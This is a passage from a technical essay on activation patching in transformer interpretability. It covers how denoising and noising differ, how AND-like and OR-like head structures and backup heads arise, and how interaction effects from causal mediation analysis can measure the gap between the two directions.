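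Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, took ten heads from the same circuit and ran all 1,024 combinations of keeping and mean-ablating them. For each pair, they measured synergy, the most by which the heads' joint contribution exceeded the sum of their separate contributions, and redundancy, the most by which it fell short of that sum. An induction head (L5H5) paired with the S-inhibition heads averaged 0.383 for synergy and 0.003 for redundancy, which is AND-like. The same head paired with a duplicate-token head, which also responds to repeated names, scored 0 for synergy and 0.226 for redundancy, which is OR-like. One head can thus be part of either structure, depending on its partner. Chen and colleagues found the same general pattern when they sorted the connections of the IOI circuit into gates. The inputs to an AND gate usually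 came from heads with different functions, while the inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same function.

OR-like behaviour usually comes from parallel heads that do the same job, or from later components that compensate when an earlier one is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) documented such compensation between layers, even in language models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might have taught it to cope with damage. The compensation tends to be incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda, citing that work, write that if a removed component had added X to the logits, the backup restores about 0.7X. Noising therefore still shows a drop of about 0.3X, as in the toy model with a ceiling of 1.3.

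Some of the compensation does not need a second component. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream by its overall size, so removing one large term can enlarge all the others. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) isolated this effect by ablating a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where the model's design means that only the final normalisation can respond. Across many layers, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but this figure is rough because individual values were so noisy that they had to be capped between 0 and 100%. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL. The output was 0.97 logits higher than it would have been if the rest of the model had not responded, and changes in other heads and MLPs accounted for 0.51 of that.

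A small noising effect can also occur without a backup. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) presents evidence that some apparent self-repair comes from components that already oppose the ablated one in the intact model, and oppose it less once that component is ablated. Comparing D with N can help separate the two explanations. If a later component always cancels 70% of what a head writes, patching the head has 30% of its direct effect in both directions. A backup that activates only when the head fails reduces N and leaves D large. L9H9's D is almost nine times its N, which does not fit this simple kind of constant opposition.

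It is unclear how common true redundancy is. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown a group of simultaneously active components in a large language model in which any one would be sufficient on its own. He expected most overlapping causes to be additive, each with a measurable effect. Evidence since then suggests a mixture of redundancy and additivity, in which effects shrink in one patching direction but seldom vanish.

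Inferring the structure from the disagreement alone is also risky, because an AND is not the only arrangement that can make N larger than D. L10H7, for example, works against the right answer. Both its effects are negative, and N is larger only because it is closer to zero. This means that the head does less harm in the clean run than in the corrupted one, not that it is one of several inputs the behaviour needs.

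## What "sufficient" and "necessary" mean in a patching result

The claims that Heimersheim and Nanda attach to denoising and noising are "sufficient to restore" and "necessary to maintain". The verbs matter as much as the adjectives. Only a run that has lost the behaviour can have it restored, and only a run that still has it can maintain it, so each claim is tied to a starting point. Written out in full for a set of components S, the claims are:

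- Sufficient to restore: when the model runs on this corrupted prompt, giving S its activations from this clean prompt is enough to bring this score back to its clean level.
- Necessary to maintain: when the model runs on this clean prompt, giving S its activations from this corrupted prompt is enough to bring this score down to its corrupted level.

Changing the score or either prompt can change whether a patching result shows sufficiency or necessity. Both claims also need a threshold, because most effects are partial. Restoring the best single state that Meng and colleagues found recovered 47% of the lost probability, and whether that counts as "sufficient" is a matter of convention. It is safer to report the normalised effect and keep "sufficient" and "necessary" for values close to 1.

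### How the claims differ from logical sufficiency and necessity

In logic, A is sufficient for B if B holds whenever A holds, and necessary for B if B never holds without A. Both definitions cover all cases, but a patch tests just one. Suppose S has a clean activation and every other part, except those S feeds into, can be either clean or corrupted. A clean S is logically sufficient for the behaviour only if the behaviour appears in every mixture of those states. Denoising tests only the mixture in which all the other parts are corrupted. Likewise, a clean S is logically necessary only if the behaviour is absent in every mixture when S is corrupted, and noising tests only the mixture in which all the other parts are clean.

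These are good cases to try if making another part clean never hurts the behaviour. The behaviour is then hardest to restore when all the other parts are corrupted, and hardest to break when they are all clean. A patch that succeeds in the hardest case would succeed in all the others, so the patching claim and the logical claim are equivalent.

Real models violate the assumption, since some heads work against the right answer, as L10H7 does in GPT-2 small. Consider three components and the output

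(A AND NOT B) OR C

The output is 1 in the clean run, where all three are on, and 0 in the corrupted run, where all three are off. Denoising A alone gives 1, so A is sufficient to restore the output. But denoising A and B together gives 0, because B suppresses A. A is therefore sufficient when the other two are off, but not in general.

### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit: cross-sections and members

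In Heimersheim and Nanda's hypothetical circuit, noising any part breaks the completion, from the two words' embeddings to head L0H0 and neuron L1N42. Denoising one part at a time restores the completion only at the neuron, because its clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps.

Several sets of parts restore the completion:

| Denoised set | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Output of L1N42 | The output receives the clean value directly |
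| Output of L0H0 and embedding of "Peace" | The neuron recomputes its clean value from two clean inputs |
| Embeddings of "Nobel" and "Peace" | The head recomputes its clean output, and then the neuron does |

In each case, every route by which the difference between the prompts could reach the output passes through the denoised set. Heimersheim and Nanda call such a set a cross-section of the circuit. Denoising a cross-section always restores the clean output, because all later parts then receive the same inputs as in the clean run. Parts before the cross-section can keep their corrupted values.

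Sufficiency is easy to achieve with a large set. For example, the whole residual stream after any layer is a cross-section, so a success is informative only if the set is small. Success also doesn't show that the set is necessary, because in an OR-like structure one clean input restores the output even while the other route stays corrupted. A successful denoising set is therefore a cross-section of one mechanism that can produce the behaviour, and there may be others.

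A successful noising patch instead shows that the patched part belongs to the circuit. If changing that part of the clean run changes the output, the part lies on some chain of connections that carried the change to the output. The patch does not show what else belongs to the circuit, and a failed patch does not rule a part out, because a backup may have taken over. When a researcher noises a whole set of parts, success shows only that at least one of them belongs to the circuit. For example, noising all of layer 0 would break the "Prize" completion even though only one of the layer's heads has a role.

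Heimersheim and Nanda use path patching to count the connections each test requires. Denoising a cross-section of two connections, from "Nobel" to L0H0 and from "Peace" to L1N42, is enough to restore the completion. Noising everything outside the circuit is harmless only if the full circuit of three connections stays clean, namely those two and the one from L0H0 to L1N42. The counts differ because, in the denoising run, the third connection becomes clean without a patch once the head receives "Nobel". In the noising run, a connection that the researcher has overwritten cannot recover, so the researcher has to leave it unpatched. The neuron's connection to the output must stay clean too, although Heimersheim and Nanda leave it out of their count.

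Whether a component counts as necessary also depends on the replacement value. *Retrieval and competition* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) studies ESM2-8M, a small protein language model that fills in masked amino acids. It nearly always predicts methionine at the first position, because most proteins start with it. The model encodes positions by rotating the vectors that its attention heads compare. Removing the rotation at the masked position in any single layer lowered the methionine logit but left the prediction intact. Replacing it with the rotation for a different position misdirected the attention of the head that writes the methionine signal. A researcher who tried only the wrong rotation might conclude that the right one is necessary, even though the model still predicts methionine with no rotation at that position in that layer.

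### Neither result implies the other

The four-run table shows why neither claim implies the other. Set the clean score to 1 and the corrupted score to 0. The denoising result then depends only on Y01 and the noising result only on Y10, and a network can produce any combination of the two:

| Y01 (denoising) | Y10 (noising) | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Sufficient and necessary | L1N42 |
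| 0 | 0 | Necessary only | L0H0 |
| 1 | 1 | Sufficient only | L1N42, if a second neuron did the same job |
| 0 | 1 | Neither | An irrelevant part, or one input to a nested AND/OR structure |

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* contains an algebraic proof of a related separation, between patching and ablation. In its simplified model, several carriers each add a fixed direction to the residual stream. Carrier i is scaled by a coefficient αᵢ that depends on the prompt, and each unit of it adds βᵢ to a score. The model gives one answer if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. For a donor prompt A and a receiver prompt B:

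patching carrier i from A into B changes the score by βᵢ(αᵢ(A) − αᵢ(B))

ablating carrier i on B changes the score by −βᵢαᵢ(B)

To show that the two can differ on whether the answer flips, the proof uses n ≥ 2 carriers. Each has β = 1 and a coefficient of 1 on A and −½ on B, and the score on B is −1. Patching any one carrier adds 1.5, which raises the score to 0.5 and flips the answer. Ablating any one adds only 0.5, which raises the score to −0.5 and leaves the answer unchanged. The paper calls this sufficiency without necessity.

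That necessity is not the one noising tests. Ablating a carrier on B tests whether B's own answer depends on it, whereas noising tests whether A's answer does. But the same family of carriers separates denoising from noising as well. Call A clean and B corrupted. The clean score is then 1.5n − 1, and noising one carrier lowers it by 1.5:

| Number of carriers | Clean score | Corrupted score | One carrier denoised | One carrier noised |
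|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | −1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Denoising any one carrier flips the answer, but noising flips it only when applied to all n carriers. Judged by whether the answer flips, each carrier is therefore sufficient but not necessary, even though D and N are both 1.5. This is because a denoising patch has to overcome a deficit of 1, while a noising patch has to remove a surplus of at least 2.

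### Mackie's INUS condition

Philosophers of causation had already found that ordinary causes are often neither necessary nor sufficient. In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), J. L. Mackie discussed a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, because something else could have started a fire, and it was not sufficient, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. Mackie proposed that a cause is typically an INUS condition, meaning an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a larger condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*.

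This describes redundant circuits well. In a network with the output (A AND B) OR (E AND F), every input is an INUS condition. To establish that for A, a researcher needs four runs:

| Patch | Output | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Denoise A and B | 1 | The pair is sufficient |
| Denoise B alone | 0 | A is a necessary part of the pair |
| Denoise A alone | 0 | A is insufficient |
| Noise A and B | 1 | The pair is unnecessary |

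Noising A by itself leaves the output at 1, so the usual test of necessity would miss it. To test whether a component is a "necessary part" in Mackie's sense, a researcher finds a set of components that restores the behaviour, leaves that component out, and checks whether the set still works. These runs take little compute once the researcher has a working set, but finding one can require searching many combinations.

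Jedryszek and Crook's results come close to a measured example, although the two researchers zeroed components rather than using a second prompt. Head L6H8, which writes the methionine signal, produced the right prediction in only 5% of sequences when working alone at the masked position. An earlier head, L1H8, was right in 50% alone, and the two together reached 100%. So L6H8 was insufficient alone, but the pair needed it to work across all the sequences. Zeroing L6H8 in the otherwise intact model broke the prediction in about 65% of sequences. In the remaining third or so, other components must have been able to produce the prediction without it, so L6H8 was not necessary in the full model for those sequences.

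### Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Judea Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation* (1999) turns the two conditions into probabilities. For a possible cause x and an outcome y:

PN, the probability of necessity = the probability that y would not have occurred without x, given that x and y both occurred

PS, the probability of sufficiency = the probability that x would have produced y, given that neither occurred

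Both definitions fit patching closely. Let x mean that the component has its clean activation, and y that the model gives the right answer. In unpatched runs, the component has its clean activation only on clean prompts. So x and y both occur in the successful clean runs, and noising removes x from those runs. Neither occurs in the corrupted runs where the model fails to give the right answer, and denoising adds x to those runs.

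In a hypothetical experiment with 200 pairs of prompts, the model gives the right answer on 190 of the clean prompts, and noising a head breaks this behaviour in 57 of those runs. The behaviour is absent on 180 of the corrupted prompts, and denoising the same head restores it on 18 of those.

PN = 57 / 190 = 0.30

PS = 18 / 180 = 0.10

Pearl also defines the probability that a cause is both necessary and sufficient, meaning that y would occur with x and would not occur without it. Here, this probability is the share of all 400 clean and corrupted runs in which the component's state determines the outcome, or (57 + 18) / 400 ≈ 0.19. This number combines the two directions, so a head that is necessary in every clean run but never sufficient to restore a corrupted one would score about 0.5, as would a head with the opposite pattern. Reporting PN and PS separately distinguishes these cases.

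Estimating these probabilities requires recording whether the behaviour is present or absent for each pair, in both directions. An average score is not enough, because a mean normalised D of 0.1 could come from full recovery in a tenth of the pairs, which gives a PS of 0.1, or from 10% recovery in every pair, which probably gives a PS of 0. However, PN and PS share the weakness of any yes-or-no score, as the n carriers show.

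Pearl derived formulas for estimating PN and PS from ordinary statistics, because nobody can observe how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it. The simplest formulas assume that whether the cause is present is independent of the background conditions. Patching data violate that assumption, because the component's natural state changes with the prompt. But a researcher with access to the model can run the alternative directly, so they don't need the formulas.

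### Whether patching can establish necessity at all

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that patching identifies only a sufficient "control handle" and that necessity needs stronger evidence. They rely on Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which has three rungs:

1. Association: does the activation correlate with the behaviour?
2. Intervention: does changing the activation change the behaviour, on average?
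3. Counterfactual: for this particular input, would the output have been different if the activation had been different?

Evidence from one rung of Pearl's causal ladder does not in general answer questions on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues place patching on the second rung because it shows that overwriting S shifts the output on average over a set of prompts. They place necessity on the third because it concerns what would have happened on a specific input. In Pearl's account, answering a third-rung question takes three steps: infer the hidden factors behind the observed case, change the variable of interest, and work out the result while holding those factors fixed. In their view, patching performs the second step but lacks the causal model that the other two require.

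The argument is strong for patients and much weaker for neural networks. A patient's hidden factors are unknown, and no one can give a patient the drug and withhold it at the same moment. A network's output scores (logits) depend only on its weights and its input. The researcher has both, so the network's own code serves as the causal model. Joshi and colleagues write the necessity claim as an inequality between the output on one input with S set to zero and the ordinary output on that input. Anyone can check it by running the model twice. If the model samples its words at random, the researcher can fix the random numbers or read the logits before sampling.

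The disagreement is also partly about words. Joshi and colleagues illustrate patching with a noising experiment, in which they copy head L9H6's activation from a corrupted run into a run on an IOI sentence. They warn that the result shows sufficiency without necessity. But saying that corrupting the head is sufficient to *change* the output is the same as saying that its clean activation is necessary to *maintain* the output.

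Their objection holds up better against claims that go beyond the patched run:

- An average effect over many prompts does not show that the component was necessary on any particular one. The researcher has to look at the individual results.
- The claim has to specify what stays fixed. If later heads can respond to the patch, a backup may save the behaviour, while with those heads frozen the same patch may break it. These are two different counterfactuals, and both are legitimate.
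- A patch changes an activation, not a concept. Showing that a model needed a head's clean output does not show that it needed "the information that John is repeated", unless separate evidence links the two.
- Necessity in one run does not make S *the* mechanism, because other mechanisms may produce the behaviour on other prompts.

Joshi and colleagues do not settle when patching matches a true counterfactual in transformers, and they recommend testing both directions as a practical step. They also examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, using a language model for the first annotations, and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. For example, the papers often used the phrase "*the* circuit" when patching had shown only *a* circuit.

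### Other meanings of the two words

Many papers use "sufficient" for a harder test, in which the part must work with everything else switched off. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) looks for small sets of weights that predict the next token from the current token alone. It calls a set sufficient if the model makes these predictions with all its other weights set to zero, except the embeddings and normalisation. In Pythia 1B, a language model with a billion parameters, 0.17% of the non-embedding weights were enough for the predictions to reach a correlation of 0.959 with true two-word statistics.

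Chang and Bergen's reason for the stricter test is that a circuit working inside a full model may rely on features that the rest of the model computes. Denoising is open to this objection because it tests whether S supplies the missing difference between two prompts, not whether S can do the whole task.

The two tests can give opposite results for the same component. In their patching experiments, Jedryszek and Crook used an input with the first position masked as the clean run and one with a later position masked as the corrupted run. Copying in the clean output of the last layer's attention at the masked token fully restored the preference for methionine, but that output already contains the results of the earlier layers. When they instead kept only the attention in layers 1 and 6 and zeroed everything else at every position, the model predicted methionine in 0% of cases, so the last attention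 layer is far from sufficient to compute the prediction. Restoring three early MLPs at the start-of-sequence token, with the two attention layers active at the masked token, raised the rate to 80.4%.

Isolating a circuit has its own problems. Jedryszek and Crook's isolated circuit also predicted methionine at 41% of later positions, where the full model never did, because the competing circuits were gone. A search for weights that work in isolation can also succeed in a network that never learned the task. Chang and Bergen put trained embeddings into an otherwise untrained Pythia 1B and found a subnetwork that matched the two-word statistics as closely as one from the fully trained model (0.986 against 0.987, with no pressure to keep either subnetwork small). Their ablations are therefore important. Removing the subnetwork from a trained model did severe damage, while removing a random one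 of the same size and layout did almost none. Their "necessary and sufficient" still refers to two different behaviours, because the subnetwork is sufficient for two-word predictions and necessary for reasonable next-token predictions in general.

"Necessary" varies as well. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how models choose "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Their score G is the log-probability of "is" minus that of "are". With the singular sentence as the clean prompt, their two measures are:

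necessity = (G clean − G with average activations) / G clean

sufficiency = (G clean − G with activations from the plural sentence) / (G clean − G corrupted)

The sufficiency measure equals the normalised noising effect, which Heimersheim and Nanda would read as a test of necessity. Both readings are correct, because the same run counts as denoising when the plural verb is the behaviour being studied.

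However, the two measures are on different scales. Suppose G is 3 on the singular sentence and −3 on the plural one. An intervention that leaves the model with no preference scores 3/3 = 1 on necessity but only 3/6 = 0.5 on sufficiency. Yao and colleagues count a set of neurons as the circuit once both measures reach 50%. In this example, the intervention must halve the preference in the necessity test and eliminate it in the sufficiency test.

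The meaning of "sufficient" can shift even within a single survey. Barez and colleagues define a part as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that part is active, but the test they give for this is denoising, which leaves the rest of the model running. Elsewhere in the survey, they score sufficiency by replacing everything outside the part.

| Source | "Sufficient" | "Necessary" |
|---|---|---|
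| Heimersheim and Nanda | Clean activations restore the behaviour in a corrupted run | Corrupted activations break the behaviour in a clean run |
| Chang and Bergen | The weights work with nearly all others at zero | Ablating the weights ruins next-token prediction |
| Jedryszek and Crook | The components work with all others zeroed | Zeroing the components breaks the prediction |
| Yao and colleagues | Activations from the paired sentence shift the verb | Average activations remove the preference for the right verb |
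| Barez and colleagues | Either denoising or replacing everything else | Ablating the part removes the behaviour |

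## Measuring the disagreement as an interaction effect

Whatever names a paper gives its two results, a researcher who has run both directions can subtract one from the other. The difference is the interaction:

INT = N − D

INT = (Y11 − Y10) − (Y01 − Y00)

INT = Y11 − Y01 − Y10 + Y00

Computing INT needs no runs beyond those for N and D. In the invented example from earlier, the clean run scored 3.6, the corrupted run 0, the denoised run 0.1 and the noised run 2.5, so INT is 3.6 − 0.1 − 2.5 + 0 = 1.0. The head adds 1.0 more to the score when the rest of the model is clean than when it is corrupted.

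The same four terms can be grouped in two other ways:

INT = (Y11 − Y01) − (Y10 − Y00)

INT = (Y11 − Y00) − [(Y01 − Y00) + (Y10 − Y00)]

In the first grouping, each bracket is the effect of making the rest of the model clean, with the component clean in one bracket and corrupted in the other. The component therefore changes the effect of the rest by as much as the rest changes the effect of the component, so INT is symmetric between the component and the rest. In the second grouping, INT is the whole gap minus what the component and the rest each restore alone. The head alone restores 0.1, the rest alone restores 2.5, and together they restore 3.6, so INT is 1.0.

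### Values for the pure structures

For component A in a network with two inputs, "the rest of the model" is simply B:

| Structure | Y11 | Y01 | Y10 | Y00 | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These values follow from the formulas for the three structures, which are ab for AND, a + b − ab for OR, and a + b for addition. Any score that depends on two on/off inputs has the form c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃ab, and substituting the four states into the definition of INT leaves only c₃, the coefficient of the product term.

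Partial thresholds and ceilings give intermediate values of INT. The toy function ReLU(x − 0.5) has a D of 0.5 and an N of 1, so its INT is +0.5. The function with a ceiling at 1.3 has a D of 1 and an N of 0.3, so its INT is −0.7.

Component C, which combines its inputs, has an INT of 0 in all three structures because its D and N are equal. The interaction appears at the inputs to a gate, not at the gate itself.

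### Where the measure comes from

In causal mediation analysis, the prompt is the treatment, the component is the mediator and the score is the outcome. The indirect effect is the part of the treatment's effect that passes through the mediator, and the direct effect is the rest. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that when a treatment and a mediator interact to cause disease, even a trial that randomises both cannot separate the two effects. According to Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, researchers then abandoned these effects for nine years.

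Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, revived direct and indirect effects with definitions based on the drug and aspirin example. The indirect effect is the change in outcome when patients don't get the drug but each takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. The direct effect is the change when patients get the drug but take only as much aspirin as they would have without it. Estimating these effects in people takes strong assumptions, but in a network it takes only two patched runs. For the indirect effect, we run the corrupted prompt with the component's clean activation, which gives Y01. For the direct effect, we run the clean prompt with the component's corrupted activation, which gives Y10.

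Tyler VanderWeele gave the interaction a term of its own in 2013, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues apply that three-way split to transformers:

total effect = pure indirect effect + pure direct effect + interaction

Y11 − Y00 = (Y01 − Y00) + (Y10 − Y00) + INT

In the invented example, this is 3.6 = 0.1 + 2.5 + 1.0. The pure indirect effect is D. Adding INT to it gives N, which Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the natural indirect effect. Pearl uses that name for D when the corrupted prompt is the reference:

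| Contrast | Vaidvanathan and colleagues | Pearl |
|---|---|---|
| D = Y01 − Y00 | Pure indirect effect | Natural indirect effect |
| N = Y11 − Y10 | Natural indirect effect | Natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from clean to corrupted, with the sign flipped |
| Y10 − Y00 | Pure direct effect | Natural direct effect |

The four runs can be pictured as the corners of a square, with two paths from the corrupted corner to the clean one. Restoring the component first gains D, and restoring the rest then gains Y11 − Y01. Restoring the rest first gains Y10 − Y00, and restoring the component then gains N. The gains along each path add up to the total effect, as Pearl proved in more general terms. Adding D to Y10 − Y00 combines the first steps of different paths, so the sum differs from the total effect by INT. In a linear model INT is 0, so the sum equals the total effect.

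The interaction can be the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* borrows the example of a drug that activates certain proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the pure direct and indirect effects are both 0, although the patient recovers. Recovery is an AND of the two, and a denoising experiment on the proteins would show no effect.

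Epidemiologists also use a four-way split, which adds a "reference interaction" for cases where the mediator already differs from a chosen fixed level without the treatment. In the formulas in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, this term is zero when the fixed level equals the mediator's untreated value. The term is unnecessary in patching because the fixed level is the corrupted activation, which is the untreated value. The remaining interaction in those formulas is the same contrast of four outcomes as INT.

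When researchers add up the scores of several components, the sum depends on how the interaction is divided among them. Noising includes the whole interaction in each input's score, while denoising includes it in neither. Under AND, the two values of N sum to 2 and the two values of D sum to 0, while the total effect is 1. Under OR, the N values sum to 0 and the D values sum to 2. Averaging D and N gives each input 0.5 in both structures, so the scores sum to the total effect but no longer distinguish AND from OR.

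### Why every component has a bypass

There is only something to separate if the prompt can affect the score by a route that misses the component. In a transformer such a route always exists, because a component only adds to the residual stream. For an attention head, Vaidvanathan and colleagues define the bypass as everything else in that sum: the stream as it stood before the layer, plus the outputs of the other heads in that layer. For an MLP, it is the stream from which the MLP takes its input. (Pythia models run a layer's attention and MLP side by side, so a head's bypass there includes the MLP as well.)

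The bypass stays corrupted during denoising but clean during noising. Later layers receive only the sum of the bypass and the component's output, and layer normalisation, attention and neuron thresholds can each make the effect of one term depend on the other.

A bypass makes an interaction possible but doesn't guarantee one. INT is 0 if either the component or the bypass has the same activation on both prompts, or if the later computation adds the effects of the two changes. Otherwise, its size depends on how much the activations of the component and the bypass change between prompts, and on how nonlinear the later computation is between the four runs.

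Most transformers built with Tracr, a compiler that turns small programs into network weights, fall under the additive case. Tracr stores each program variable in separate directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested 129 such programs and found that in 99 of them, the absolute value of INT was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. Researchers use these models as benchmarks for circuit-finding methods because they know the correct circuit in advance. A method can therefore score well on them without being tested on the disagreement between D and N that occurs in trained models.

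### The output scale can create an interaction

INT also depends on the units of the score. Suppose A and B each add 4 to the log-odds of the right answer, whatever the other does. (When a model chooses between two names, the logit difference is the log-odds of one against the other.) A researcher could read the same outputs as log-odds or as probabilities, and could start from a low baseline or a higher one:

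| Clean inputs | Log-odds −6 + 4A + 4B | As a probability | Log-odds −2 + 4A + 4B | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −6 | 0.002 | −2 | 0.119 |
| One | −2 | 0.119 | 2 | 0.881 |
| Both | 2 | 0.881 | 6 | 0.998 |
| **INT** | **0** | **about +0.64** | **0** | **about −0.64** |

In log-odds, D and N are 4 in both cases. In probabilities, the low baseline gives a D of 0.12 and an N of 0.76, which looks like an AND. The higher baseline reverses the two numbers, which looks like an OR. A and B combine in the same way in both cases, but the probabilities differ because the curve that converts log-odds to probabilities is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. This is a smooth version of the cut-off problem with yes-or-no scores.

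The conversion can also hide an interaction. If the four probabilities are 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, INT is 0, but in log-odds it is about −0.50. Because an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it, a reported INT means little unless the scale is also reported. The logit difference is again the safest choice for transformers, since an INT measured on it at least does not come from the softmax.

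### Two components at once

INT compares a component with everything else together. To ask about a particular pair, a researcher noises both members in the same run. Write Y(A) for the score of the clean run with A noised, Y(A, B) for the score with both noised, and Y(none) for the ordinary clean run. For two components, the general theorem of Vaidvanathan and colleagues says:

N(A, B) = N(A) + N(B) + xINT(A, B)

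xINT(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(none)

Writing each N as a difference from Y(none) turns the first line into the second. The cross-component term xINT is how much A's noising effect grows when B is already corrupted, which equals how much B's effect grows when A is already corrupted.

| Structure | N(A) + N(B) | N(A, B) | xINT(A, B) | INT of A, and of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 2 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
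| A OR B | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| A + B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain: A feeds B, B feeds the output | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

For AND and OR, xINT has the opposite sign from INT, so readers who confuse the two can easily misread a paper. INT is positive when the component matters more with a *clean* background, and xINT is positive when it matters more with a *corrupted* partner. In a network with only two inputs, the partner is the whole background, so xINT is exactly −INT.

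The chain shows why the sign of xINT cannot identify the structure. In both a chain and an AND, corrupting A already breaks the output, and corrupting B as well does no further damage. Restoring A alone, however, recovers the output in a plain chain but not in an AND. The values of INT distinguish the two in these toy cases, but in a real model INT also includes each component's interactions with all the others, so the comparison is less clear. The negative cross terms between the S-inhibition heads and the earlier heads in the IOI circuit therefore show that the members of each pair depend on each other or lie on the same route, but do not by themselves show an AND.

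GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien mapped the circuit for this task in 2023. They described its early MLPs as a chain in which each relies on the ones before it, except that MLP2 does not rely on MLP1. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated these MLPs singly and in pairs, replacing each MLP's output with its average over prompts whose first year ended in 01. They scored the model by the mean logit of the valid endings minus the mean logit of the invalid ones.

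| Pair | xINT |
|---|---|
| MLP0 and MLP1 | −0.286 |
| MLP0 and MLP2 | −0.391 |
| MLP0 and MLP3 | −0.361 |
| MLP1 and MLP3 | −0.039 |
| MLP1 and MLP2 | +0.216 |
| MLP2 and MLP3 | +0.134 |

Ablating MLP1 alone lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP2 alone lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of the two, so each partly compensates for the loss of the other. In the last row, the term is positive even though MLP3 relies on MLP2, which should make it negative. The likely reason is that the two also overlap in function and the overlap outweighs the dependence. The term measures only the net effect of these two relations. The signs were the same under true noising, where the researchers used activations from each prompt's own corrupted partner.

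For larger sets, the theorem adds a term for every pair, every triple and so on. A set of n components has 2ⁿ − n − 1 of these terms, or about 67 million for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, which is too many to measure individually. Their sum is still easy to get by subtracting the single-component noising effects from the joint noising effect, but single-component scores alone are not enough to predict it.

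### What an interaction of zero leaves open

An INT of 0 means only that D and N are equal. Both may be large, as they are for component C in the truth tables, or both may be 0 for a component that matters. In the nested structure (A OR B) AND (E OR F), D, N and INT are all 0 for every input, although the cross term for A and B is +1. All three are also 0 for a silent backup head.

An INT of 0 also doesn't prove that a component works independently of the rest. For example, a three-input XOR outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are on. All three inputs are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run.

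| | A on | A off |
|---|---|---|
| B and E on | 1 | 0 |
| One of B and E on | 0 | 1 |
| B and E off | 1 | 0 |

The first and last rows contain the four runs of a patching experiment. D and N are both 1, so INT is 0 and A appears to contribute additively. In the middle row, which neither denoising nor noising covers, turning A on has the opposite effect.

Aghilar and colleagues prove a related result about scores for pairs of inputs, averaged over many backgrounds. When the inputs to the XOR are three independent fair coin flips, one family of such scores is 0 for every pair, even though the output depends on all three inputs jointly. Another family spreads the three-way effect over the pairs as values of +1/4 or −1/4, which a reader could mistake for pairwise cooperation or redundancy.

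Averaging over prompts can also produce a zero. A head that is AND-like on half the prompts and OR-like on the other half has a mean INT near 0, so the spread across prompts matters as much as the mean.

### Whether to remove the interaction or keep it

Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue for keeping the interaction term (INT) that noising "contains" and using it as a diagnostic. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who object in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* to the habit of treating this term as a statistical nuisance. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and in their simplified account the inflammation leads to cancer only while the reflux continues. High radiation exposure damages the gonads, and that damage causes infertility even after the exposure has ended. D is 0 for inflammation but not for gonadal damage, and a doctor would want to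 know which kind of damage a patient has.

INT is worth keeping, and it needs no extra runs once both directions have been run. Reporting only D, the obvious way to remove INT, hides every input to an AND. Removing it completely would require testing the component against every combination of the others, which is infeasible for a large model.

Calling D the "pure" effect may be misleading, because D is the component's effect against a corrupted background, which is no more neutral than the clean one. If we study the other prompt's answer instead, D and N swap, so INT changes sign and the effect that was "pure" now contains the interaction. It seems better to treat D and N equally, as two conditional effects with INT as the difference between them, than to treat N as a contaminated version of D.

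Vaidvanathan and colleagues also suggest that INT can identify cases in which a researcher may trust single-component results without a combinatorial search. The nested gates and the XOR are counterexamples to any strong version of this claim. A large INT is a good reason to distrust a ranking from one patching direction and start testing pairs, but a small INT is weaker evidence that single-component results can be trusted, because some of the structures that most need a combinatorial search also have a small INT.

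Inferring a *mechanism* from INT is even harder. Ikram and VanderWeele's examples are hypothetical, and they assume that neither the exposure nor the mediator ever prevents the outcome. Transformers violate that assumption whenever a head makes the right answer less likely. The evidence that INT reflects what heads do in a real model comes mostly from the IOI circuit, where Wang and colleagues had already sorted the heads into roles by ablating whole groups. Vaidvanathan and colleagues acknowledge that other models and tasks may not divide into roles so neatly, and that without known roles the INT values could be uninterpretable mixtures.

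## How the choice of corrupted prompt changes the disagreement

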